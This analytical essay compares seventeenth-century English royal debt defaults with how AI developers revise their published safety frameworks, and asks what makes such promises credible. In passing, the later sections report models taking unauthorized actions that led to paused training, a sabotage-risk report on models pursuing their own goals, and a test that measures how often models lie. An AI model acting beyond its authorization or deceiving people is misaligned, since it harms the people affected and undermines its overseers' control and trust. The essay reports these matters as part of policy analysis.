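# What makes AI developers' safety commitments credible to distant outsiders

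## Why a sincere promise may not be believed

A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep even when the promiser would gain by breaking it. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain why lenders trust some governments and refuse others. The same question now arises about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Most people with a stake in these frameworks are distant outsiders, meaning people who are affected by a promise but cannot observe the promiser's conduct directly and have no private channel to the promiser. Regulators abroad and members of the public are examples.

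Lenders to the English Crown in the seventeenth century faced a similar problem, because a king could sincerely promise to repay a loan and still be a bad risk. Kings paid late, changed the terms and sometimes stopped paying. After the revolution of 1688, lenders came to trust the English state with sums that no earlier king could have raised. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) traces the change largely to Parliament, whose consent the Crown now needed before it could alter the terms of its debts. Other historians give more of the credit to party coalitions, or to taxes and finance.

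### A loan to a king

Suppose a king borrows £1,000 from a London merchant for a year at 10 percent. He means to repay it. The country is at peace, customs duties are coming in, and he expects to want another loan soon. Six months later a war starts, and the £1,100 he will owe could buy beef and gunpowder for the fleet. Because he already has the merchant's money, he now does better by keeping the £1,100 than by repaying the loan.

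This problem is called time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best plan to follow when the time comes. If the king gives in to it, he reneges, breaking the promise or changing its terms without the consent of those who relied on it. He can refuse outright to pay, but he can also renege by paying two years late or by announcing that he will pay 8 percent instead of 10.

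Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, cites a result from the theory of taxation that even a ruler who cares only about his subjects' welfare has a reason to default on his debts. Ordinary taxes do harm because people respond to them, for instance by working less when wages are taxed. Lenders who have already handed over their money can no longer respond, so taking it then looks like the least harmful tax available. The harm comes earlier, if lenders expect a default and decide not to lend.

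Before deciding whether to lend, the merchant asks what the king will want to do once war has come. The economic historian Stephen Quinn, writing about the constitutional bargain between king and Parliament, describes this kind of reasoning as a decision tree that one works through from the end back to the beginning. Credibility in this sense depends on what people expect the king to do, whatever he later does. A king who would have repaid may be unable to borrow because nobody had grounds to expect repayment.

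North and Weingast describe two ways an honest king can get people to believe his promises. He can behave responsibly for so long that people come to count on it, or he can accept constraints that prevent him from breaking his word. They write that they have very seldom seen a good record work, because the strain of paying for government eventually led rulers to break their agreements. "Very seldom" is perhaps too strong, since they also cite John Veitch's finding that medieval states by and large honoured their debts, though with a series of major repudiations. A good record seems to have been enough in most years, but not when governing was especially expensive.

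### When a reputation is enough

The theory of repeated games supplies a condition under which a good name is enough to keep a promiser honest. Let g be what the promiser gains, once, by breaking the promise. Let b be what the breach costs in every later period, for example because lenders refuse new loans or charge more for them. And let d be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a benefit one period ahead is worth now. With d at 0.95 and a period of one year, £100 next year is worth £95 today, £100 the year after about £90, and so on. Added up, the future cost of the breach in today's terms is

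b·d + b·d² + b·d³ + … = b · d/(1 − d)

and a promiser who weighs only these things keeps the promise when

g ≤ b · d/(1 − d).

If g = 8 and b = 1, reneging brings in eight times what it costs in any single later year. The promise holds at d = 0.95, where the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19, but breaks at d = 0.85, where it is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. The two sides are equal at d = 8/9, roughly 0.89. A fairly small loss of patience can turn a reliable borrower into a defaulter, because d/(1 − d) changes steeply when d is close to 1.

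War moved kings across that threshold. North and Weingast mainly emphasize d. A king whose survival was at stake would discount the future heavily, because his good reputation might benefit only his successor. Suppose that d is 0.95 in peacetime and that war adds a yearly chance of losing the throne. The king benefits from next year's credit only if he is still king, so his effective d is 0.95 times his chance of keeping the throne that year. With the numbers above, he defaults once the yearly risk passes about 6.4 percent. A yearly risk of 10.5 percent lowers his effective d to 0.85.

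War also raises g, because ready money is worth more to a king with an unpaid fleet. Even at d = 0.95, the king in the example breaks his promise once g passes 19. The cost b can also fall if the king finds a second source of funds. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France took the wealth of the Templars, a military religious order, in similar circumstances. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff went further, in an argument that Stasavage also discusses. If a government that has borrowed abroad can still insure itself against bad years by paying cash in advance, losing its credit does it little harm, and it may want to default even if nobody will ever lend to it again.

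A merchant who lends in peacetime therefore learns little from how patient the king is now. He has to consider the worst year before the loan falls due. North and Weingast want constraints in addition to reputation for the same reason. The constraints have to hold the king to his promise in years when concern for his reputation is not enough.

The same condition applies to a frontier developer that has promised to hold a model back until it has finished testing for some danger. Here g is what the company gains by releasing at once, in revenue, customers and a lead over its competitors, and b is the trust it then loses with customers, regulators and its own staff. A rival about to release a comparable model raises g, because by waiting the company would now lose its lead as well as some months of income. The race may also lower d. Managers may believe that a company which falls behind this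 year will not survive, or that the next two or three years will settle who dominates the industry. If so, they will put little weight on the company's reputation ten years from now, much like a king who expects to lose his throne. This is true even if they were sincere when they made the promise. And if several rivals break similar promises around the same time, b may fall too, since outsiders have no better-behaved company to turn to.

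That argument shows only that a race could lead a company to break a promise. Outsiders can't easily judge whether g exceeds the right-hand side for a given company, because only the company has whatever figures exist.

### The forced loans

The early Stuart kings, James I and Charles I, show how a ruler borrows after losing lenders' trust. They had to pay for ordinary government mostly with income from the Crown's own lands, customs duties and feudal dues, which was not enough. North and Weingast put revenue in 1617 at £450,000 and spending at £486,000. Elizabeth I had already sold a quarter of the Crown's lands, and James sold another quarter. These sales covered the immediate deficit but reduced the Crown's income in every later year. The Stuarts also borrowed, mostly under threat, through what historians call forced loans. There were four between 1604 and 1625.

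| Year | Amount | Interest | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1604–5 | £111,891 | 10% | About £20,400 still owing in December 1609 |
| 1611–12 | £116,381 | 10% | £112,000 still owing in July 1616 |
| 1617 | £96,466 | 10%, cut to 8% in 1624 | Unpaid until 1628 |
| 1625 | £60,000 | 8% | Unpaid until 1628 |

The 1617 loan was for one year, but when it came due James paid only the interest and demanded that the lenders renew. They nominally agreed to renew each year after that, and for several years received no interest. In 1624 the Crown lowered the rate to 8 percent on its own authority, and then did not pay that either. When Charles raised another forced loan in 1626, the Crown imprisoned leading refusers or pressed them into service abroad.

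James treated buyers of titles in much the same way. He offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. The sales had raised £90,000 by 1614. He then sold more than that number, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

The prospect of losing their credit did little to restrain these kings, which North and Weingast attribute to fiscal need. The condition suggests an additional reason, which is that the kings soon had little credit left to lose. If a king can borrow only by threats, his b is close to zero, so he loses almost nothing by one more breach, and his lenders know it. By the 1630s the Crown could not borrow at all, in London or abroad. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had put in the Tower of London for safety, and numerous bankruptcies followed.

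### The Stop of the Exchequer

Civil war came next, then the execution of Charles I, a republic, and in 1660 the return of the monarchy under Charles II. His case is more interesting because for some years he did have a record of paying.

The Exchequer was the Crown's treasury. It repaid lenders out of particular taxes, in the order clerks had registered their loans, and from 1667 it issued paper repayment orders that holders could sign over to others. London's goldsmith-bankers paid the public 6 percent on deposits and invested the money in these orders. William Shaw, who edited the Treasury's records, wrote in British History Online's *Introduction* (1908) that the Crown scrupulously met its registered loan repayments until 1672. But the Crown was running out of money. Parliament had undertaken to provide £1.2 million a year, but the taxes it chose yielded between £800,000 and £900,000.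 By the end of 1671 the Crown owed about £2.25 million and had pledged its main taxes a year or more ahead.

That autumn Charles asked the bankers for a very large loan to fit out 60 ships for a war against the Dutch, and they refused outright, according to Moshe Milevsky's account in *The (early) History of (bond) Finance*. On 2 January 1672 the king stopped payment on a little over £1 million of debt, about a year's tax revenue, and kept the taxes for the fleet.

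His published declaration reads as if he meant to pay. He explained that the neighbouring states were arming and that he had no other way to keep his government safe. He promised that the stop would last no more than a year, that creditors would receive 6 percent interest in the meantime, and that "no person whatsoever shall be defrauded". Five days later the Privy Council ordered £748,015 for the fleet. Most of the Council had advised against the stop, if the Earl of Anglesey's diary is right, but they could only advise. In December the Council extended the stop to May 1673. It did not need to extend it again, because by then the Crown had collected and spent the taxes that backed each order.

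Historians disagree about how far to believe the king. In Shaw's account, Parliament gave an honest executive so little money that default became unavoidable, and Charles went on asking Parliament for money to settle with the bankers. Quinn connects the stop with a plan to escape Parliament's control over the king's money, and with the secret Treaty of Dover, under which Louis XIV of France paid Charles to join him against the Dutch. Shaw's answer to that kind of charge was that the French payments averaged about £124,000 a year, against a yearly deficit of some £400,000. His arithmetic is sound, but Quinn also counts the spoils Charles would have gained from a victory that never came. The dispute hardly matters for someone holding an order in December 1671, because the king would have stopped payment when the fleet had to sail whether he was scheming or just short of money.

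The bankers did get something back. According to Shaw's *Introduction* (1909), on British History Online, Charles provided £140,000 for two years' interest in July 1674, and from 1677 he granted the bankers annuities, with compound interest for the years he had missed. Shaw thought this scrupulously honest. But it replaced a debt repayable within a year or two with interest payments and no date for repaying the principal. North and Weingast note that much of the interest was still unpaid in 1688.

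The Crown's credit recovered quickly. By the mid-1670s the Treasury was borrowing at 8 percent, down from 10. This is awkward for the simple theory, whose formula assumes the cost b lasts forever, because here it seems to have faded within a few years. But trade was reviving, and the king's regular revenue rose from under £900,000 a year to over £1.4 million, so lenders may have charged less simply because the king was richer.

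The bankers dealt with ministers, and on 7 January 1672 the king called them to the Treasury to reassure them in person. Their depositors, who had no such access, were the distant outsiders. In a lawsuit later that year, which British History Online reproduces, the goldsmith Joseph Hornby described customers who knew nothing of the Exchequer's proceedings and whose sums were too small to be worth the trouble of lending directly. One of them, John White, left money with Hornby, went abroad, and learned of the stop when he came home. Hornby repaid part of the money, but White died before receiving the rest, and his executors had Hornby arrested. As late as 1685, the merchant Benjamin Peake was keeping another goldsmith in prison over a £1,000 debt from October 1671.

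With AI, the people in White's position are regulators in countries whose laws barely reach the developer, and members of the public almost everywhere. White could lose a deposit he had chosen to make. But if a developer releases a model it had promised to hold back, and someone uses it to break into a hospital's computers, patients who may never have dealt with the company can lose their health or their lives. They also have no loan to refuse the company next time. A foreign regulator that relied on the promise instead of making its own rule loses the chance to act before the harm.

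Charles II kept his throne, and Quinn argues that this damaged the credibility of the next king's promises. The bargain of 1660 had rested on the fear that a king who overreached would bring back civil war. Charles overreached, but when his navy failed to beat the Dutch, he made peace with Parliament and remained king. His brother James II, who succeeded him in 1685, could reasonably conclude that a failed attempt would at worst return him to where he had started. James enlarged the army, promoted Catholic officers and tried to pack Parliament with loyalists, until the rival Whigs and Tories united against him and politicians from both parties turned to William of Orange, the Dutch commander who had married James's Protestant daughter Mary. William landed with a Dutch army on 5 November 1688, James fled to France, and William and Mary took his place on 13 February 1689. William needed money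 at once for a war against France, and earlier kings had stopped paying their lenders during wars.

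## What AI developers have promised and how the promises have fared

Frontier developers' promises are longer and less specific than a king's promise to repay a merchant, which set a sum, an interest rate and a date. Most of the developers' promises are in safety frameworks, which the companies write themselves and can revise.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 shows what goes into a framework. It first sets danger thresholds. A model reaches one of them if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic tests its models against this threshold and promises safeguards for any that reach it, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security controls that protect the model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and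 they are the main thing a thief would need to run a copy. A framework may also state when the company will stop training or hold back a release until the safeguards are ready. Finally, a framework includes rules for amending it. Anthropic's board approves changes, and the company publishes the new text, with a log of what changed, by the day it takes effect.

The earliest promises were more general. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. These included having testers attack their models to find dangers before release, protecting unreleased weights, and reporting publicly what their models can and cannot do. None of the commitments named a danger at which a company would stop. Nine more companies joined later.

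Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul later that month, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports that twelve companies had a framework by early 2026.

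### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 consisted of if-then promises. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2 and the later levels still largely undefined. If a model became capable enough to need the next level, the company would have those safeguards ready or stop. It would pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", where scaling means training larger and more capable models. The blogger thezvi recalls in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when a critic found the conditions for a pause unclear, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger called them "very clear" and told the critic to read the policy.

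There was an exception for an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic has since issued eight revisions, five of them in 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed testing rules; wider exception for rivals' conduct |
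| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Promise to pause removed; roadmap, risk reports and external review added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; freedom to pause stated openly |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Oversight trust can request external reviews and approves the reviewers |
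| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Research threshold redefined again; full risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Version 3.4 was still the current one on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its list.

In its log of revisions for version 2.0, Anthropic (2026) made the unusual admission that it had fallen short of its own rules in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. In one domain, the tests were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. The company judged, plausibly, that none of this had put anyone at much risk. But it also relaxed two of these rules. It extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter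 one had led to rushed work, and replaced the required margin with an informal estimate.

Anthropic also widened the exception. Under version 2.0, it might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic argued that it would then add little to a danger that already existed. It promised that if it did lower its safeguards, it would admit how large the overall danger was and press the US government to regulate.

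Anthropic revised its policy in 2025 just before the policy first required expensive measures. In March it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, and that same month it put ASL-3 into effect for the first time. The company reasoned that the main danger was outsiders tricking a model into helping them, and that few employees could steal one. This may well be right on technical grounds, but when a company loosens its terms shortly before they apply, outsiders can't easily tell whether the reason is good or bad.

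Something similar happened in February 2026. Anthropic had promised that once a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers, it would publish a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February it announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that confirming this was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

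### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (2026) drops that sentence and the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, such as adopting security that could keep state-backed hackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

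Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause depends on its competitors. It promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
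- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety. It will then match their precautions, and delay until it does.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to catch up but will not necessarily delay anything.

No promise of delay covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The one-off gain from going ahead, g, is likely to be largest in such a race. These promises are like a king's promise to repay a loan except in wartime. Lenders could believe that promise more easily because it would be easier for the king to keep, but it would not protect them during wars, when they worried about not being repaid.

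In exchange, Anthropic added three things. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals with dates, which the company will grade itself on but does not regard as hard commitments. The second is a risk report every three to six months, in which the company explains how dangerous it thinks its models are, including some it uses only internally, and why it is going ahead. If it is going ahead largely because rivals pose the same danger anyway, the board and an oversight trust must approve the report. The third is outside review. A reviewer must read the full report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

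### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's main argument concerns collective action. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. Thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the security that higher levels might require was beyond any single company, and the research organization RAND had described its own top standard as "currently not possible".

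Williams and Freund also argue that if crossing a threshold can force a company to stop, the company has a reason not to notice that it has crossed. They disliked the revision at first but came to accept it, mainly because they thought the roadmap and the risk reports valuable enough to make up for some of what was lost. They also preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not follow, and the end of the pause promise troubled them less because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still have substantial worries. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. They are also concerned that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

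The critics care most about what people understood the policy to mean. thezvi quotes Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of Anthropic, who recalls its employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses at the mast. Habryka is recalling private conversations, but Hubinger's comment is on the record. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the "binding ourselves to the mast" impression, but noted that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always said that rivals' behaviour might lead it to do so. thezvi thinks Anthropic profited from the impression, because some people supported the company or chose to work there partly on the strength of it. If so, they acted on the promise before they could know whether Anthropic would keep it.

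The company's change to its pause commitment was both an amendment that the policy allowed and a case of reneging. The company had always reserved the right to change the text, and it published and explained the change. But reneging includes changing a promise's terms without the consent of those who relied on it, and the outsiders who relied on the pause had no say.

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy looks like reneging on the pause, though by a permitted route and with fair warning. The best defence is that the old exception had already made the pause conditional on what rivals did, but that exception does not quite cover the rewrite. Under version 2.0, Anthropic could relax its requirements only when another developer was passing a threshold unprotected and Anthropic's own added risk was small. Now it may be the first to cross. Anthropic also wrote in version 3.0, about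 a careful developer stopping while others pressed on, that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it changed the terms before the event that would have excused the change. The warning, which the Stop of the Exchequer lacked, has real value, and even thezvi thanks the company for it.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's promises, like Anthropic's, depend on what rivals do. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for dangerous capabilities rated High, and during development as well for those rated Critical. Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is adjusting the requirements, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe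 harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

As written, this is narrower than Anthropic's current position, since a rival has to release something first. But OpenAI itself decides whether each condition holds. The April 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks, and OpenAI handles political manipulation through its usage rules instead. In the December 2023 version, persuasion was one of four categories that could block a release.

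Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", with tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. In the February 2025 version, Google described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic moved to much the same position a year later. Its change drew far more anger, probably because Anthropic, unlike Google, had given the impression that its commitments were binding.

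xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took the opposite approach in August 2025 and set a number. It would deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts a model under pressure to lie and compares the answer with what the model states when nobody is pressing it. A number is easy to check. This one is also very lenient, because a model that lies in 49 percent of the test cases passes. xAI nevertheless exempted a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, from the limit. Programmers may care less than other users whether a model lies about its beliefs in conversation, but they give such a model control of their files and rely on its account of what it did.

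### Scoring the companies

Few researchers have tried to measure whether AI companies keep their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score what all sixteen signatories had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

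Those zeros are hard to interpret, because a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it scores the same as a company with no security. Companies also have sensible reasons not to publish security details. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. That distinction matters little to distant outsiders, because a promise kept in secret gives them no added reason to trust the company. The commitments were also vague enough that Wang and her colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as keeping them.

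In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues, graded twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. The grades cover only the text, so a company could score well while ignoring its framework, or lose marks for weakening a promise even if its conduct stayed the same. Both studies predate version 3.0.

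### Broken, vague, rewritten and kept

The clearest broken promises are mostly ones with a date or a number in them. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took six. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to controlling superintelligent AI. In 2024 people familiar with the team responsible for this work told *Fortune* that it never received anything close to that amount, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Anthropic's tests also ran three days late, although the delay did little harm. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a less clear case. The public could use it for several weeks in spring 2025 before Google published its safety report. About sixty British parliamentarians called this a breach of the Seoul commitments, but Google had labelled the early release experimental.

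Other promises are too vague for anyone to catch a company breaking them. It is hard to imagine evidence that Anthropic had failed to make "a significant effort", or that a company had failed to invest in security. Even a threshold with a number can be vague in practice. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly has a lot to do with AI doing the research. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which its new policy required, the company put the acceleration at less than double. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, which had access to the unredacted text, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports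 that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards "not crossed".

On 10 November, five days after that review, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found the decision in an amendment to the prospectus for the company's share offering, but found no separate announcement. This was the first serious test of a rewritten promise. The old policy would have required Anthropic to have the safeguards for the next level ready or stop, although the company never fully defined that level and has since redefined the threshold more than once. Under version 3.4, the consequences are ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development, further tests of its models' behaviour and a published account of the results. Version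 3.4 calls for a delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors holds.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a set of voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

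The delay is evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0. thezvi had understood Karnofsky to mean that Anthropic should not slow down merely because it could not prevent the theft of its weights, even past its highest research threshold. Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down largely for that reason. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had also paused training unreleased models for several weeks over the summer, after its models took unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused some work over safety concerns.

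These pauses show restraint, but they are not kept promises, because Anthropic's policy did not require them. ASL-3 is a better example of a promise kept at a cost. Anthropic had said in advance that more dangerous models would need stronger protection, and in May 2025 it put that protection in place after building new filters for the purpose. Anthropic says the cost was reasonable. It has also met some of its roadmap goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026, in Anthropic's own comparison, its automated search for ways around its biological weapons filters matched or beat the outside hackers it pays to find them, almost three months ahead of schedule.

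It is unclear how much the November delay hurt Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading American developers seldom lead one another by more than a few months. Yet the company's shares closed up 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Shares move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not consider the delay a disaster. In the spring, thezvi had promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. A six-week delay with a rising share price probably doesn't meet that standard, and it gives outsiders little idea of what the company would do if a delay threatened its place in the race.

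## Who can stop the promiser from changing the terms

No outsider had to agree before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and Charles II needed only his Privy Council's advice to suspend debt payments in the Stop of the Exchequer. Neither promise had an independent veto holder, a person or body that can block a change by refusing consent. North and Weingast argue that English credit improved after 1688 because Parliament became a veto holder.

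### What Parliament gained

According to North and Weingast, only Parliament could authorize new taxes after 1688, and the king had less income of his own to fall back on. Parliament could also audit government spending, a right they say it had never held before. The Crown now needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan.

The courts changed too. The early Stuarts had dismissed two chief justices, Coke and Crew, for ruling against the Crown, and a royal court called the Star Chamber could reverse judgments the king disliked until Parliament abolished it in 1641. After the revolution, judges kept their posts during good behaviour, so a king could remove one only after a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses.

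Suppose the king who owes a merchant £1,100 and has a fleet to supply reigns after 1688 and wants to pay two years late. He needs a statute from Parliament, which represents people with wealth to lend. He cannot delay payment by proclamation or dismiss a judge who upholds the merchant's contract. Parliament may still agree to a delay if its members prefer that to losing the war. North and Weingast consider this an advantage because the veto stops the king from acting alone but leaves room to respond to an emergency.

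Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, points out that in 1672 Charles II repudiated debts he had contracted on his own authority but not those that Parliament had authorized. Lenders therefore had some evidence, well before the revolution, that Parliament's consent made a loan safer.

Parliament could have taken the king's place and done the confiscating itself, and North and Weingast agree that its motives were no nobler than his. But it had to share power with the Crown, whereas after the civil war it had tried to govern alone. The Crown had to propose any spending, the Commons had to grant it and the Lords had to assent. Anyone who wanted a favour at public expense had to persuade all three, and a large assembly with conflicting interests is harder to persuade than a king. The royal administration that had enforced earlier confiscations was gone, and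 many people would have opposed rebuilding it. The commercially minded Whig coalition also preferred limited government, and the independent courts could resist Parliament as well as the king. North and Weingast add in a footnote that the settlement's designers worried far more about restraining the Crown than about restraining Parliament. The checks on Parliament weakened later in the eighteenth century, as the Crown lost power.

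North and Weingast call the arrangement self-enforcing because each of the main parties had a reason to keep the bargain after making it. No higher authority could have compelled a king to respect Parliament's veto, and Charles I had gone on collecting customs duties without its consent. But by 1689 the English had dethroned two kings within living memory, so William had reason to fear removal if he ignored the settlement. He also gained from it, because Parliament agreed to vote enough taxes for him to fight France. In the condition for keeping a promise, the threat of removal raised b, what a king would lose by a breach, and the new taxes lowered g, what he would gain by one, because a king who can pay for his fleet gains less by seizing his lenders' money.

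Cox doubts that the threat of removal did much to restrain kings. Deposing a king was dangerous, expensive and impossible to do gradually, and Parliament always tried something else first, such as withholding money or forcing out a minister.

### Were the rules new?

The economist Peter Murrell, the historian Stephan Epstein and others whom Cox calls minimalists object mainly that Parliament had claimed most of these powers long before 1688. The Bill of Rights of 1689 mostly restated Parliament's ancient rights over taxation. The revenues that kings had once raised on their own authority had disappeared by 1660, so every tax was already legally under Parliament's control when Charles II stopped payment. Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, adds that Parliament had passed laws calling for frequent parliaments as early as the fourteenth century and had legislated for oversight of state finances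 in 1624, 1644 and 1677. No new statute after the revolution established the supremacy of the common law.

If these rules had been enough to make the Crown's promises credible, Charles II's lenders should have been safe. Steven Pincus and James Robinson, whom Hodgson quotes, accept that English political behaviour changed radically after 1688 but conclude that North and Weingast's mechanisms cannot have caused the change.

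Weingast later replied that the revolution coordinated support for the old rules, so a king who broke them could expect united resistance. Cox argues instead that some important rules were new. Parliament began to grant taxes for short periods only, won control over new debt, and learned to hold ministers responsible for the king's acts. It also passed statutes that made a return to the old ways harder. From 1689 the king could not lawfully keep a standing army without Parliament's consent. A king set on crushing Parliament by force could still have raised troops illegally, but doing so would have revealed his plan early and given his opponents time to organize.

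Parliament also had to stop the king from choosing its members. In the 1680s the Crown rewrote the charters of many boroughs, the towns that sent members to the House of Commons. North and Weingast report that these boroughs then returned 104 members, only one of whom was a Whig, a member of the party that opposed the king. James II could have counted on such a Parliament's consent. After the revolution, Parliament reversed the court judgment that had taken away London's charter. In the Act of Settlement of 1701, it barred anyone with a Crown office or pension from sitting in the Commons, though it soon relaxed the ban to let members take certain offices if they resigned and won their seats again.

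The minimalists seem to be right that little of the text was new, and this counts against any theory that a written rule alone makes a promise credible. It counts less against the idea that Parliament's consent mattered. Before 1688, kings could sometimes evade the need for that consent, and they came close to packing Parliament. Both became much harder after 1688.

### Blocking a default and blocking a loan

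Cox's own objection to North and Weingast is that a veto over default is logically impossible when the taxes assigned to a loan are too small to pay the lenders. In March 1694 the government borrowed £1 million at 14 percent and assigned certain import duties to pay the annual interest of £140,000. Suppose the duties had yielded only £100,000. The Crown and Parliament would have had to agree on a new tax for the other £40,000, and if either had refused, the lenders would have gone short. A veto lets its holder block an action, but in this case the lenders would have needed the government to act.

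Such shortfalls were common. The taxes assigned to several loans in the 1690s did not cover the payments, and in 1698 the government set up a separate fund to make up the difference.

According to Cox, Parliament gained a veto over whether the Crown could borrow at all. In 1682 the Commons had resolved that anyone who lent to the Crown without parliamentary authority would be an enemy of Parliament. William resisted sharing control of the debt until 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and part of his customs revenue was about to expire. Cox traced the change by reading the tax bills from these years and estimating how much borrowing they authorized.

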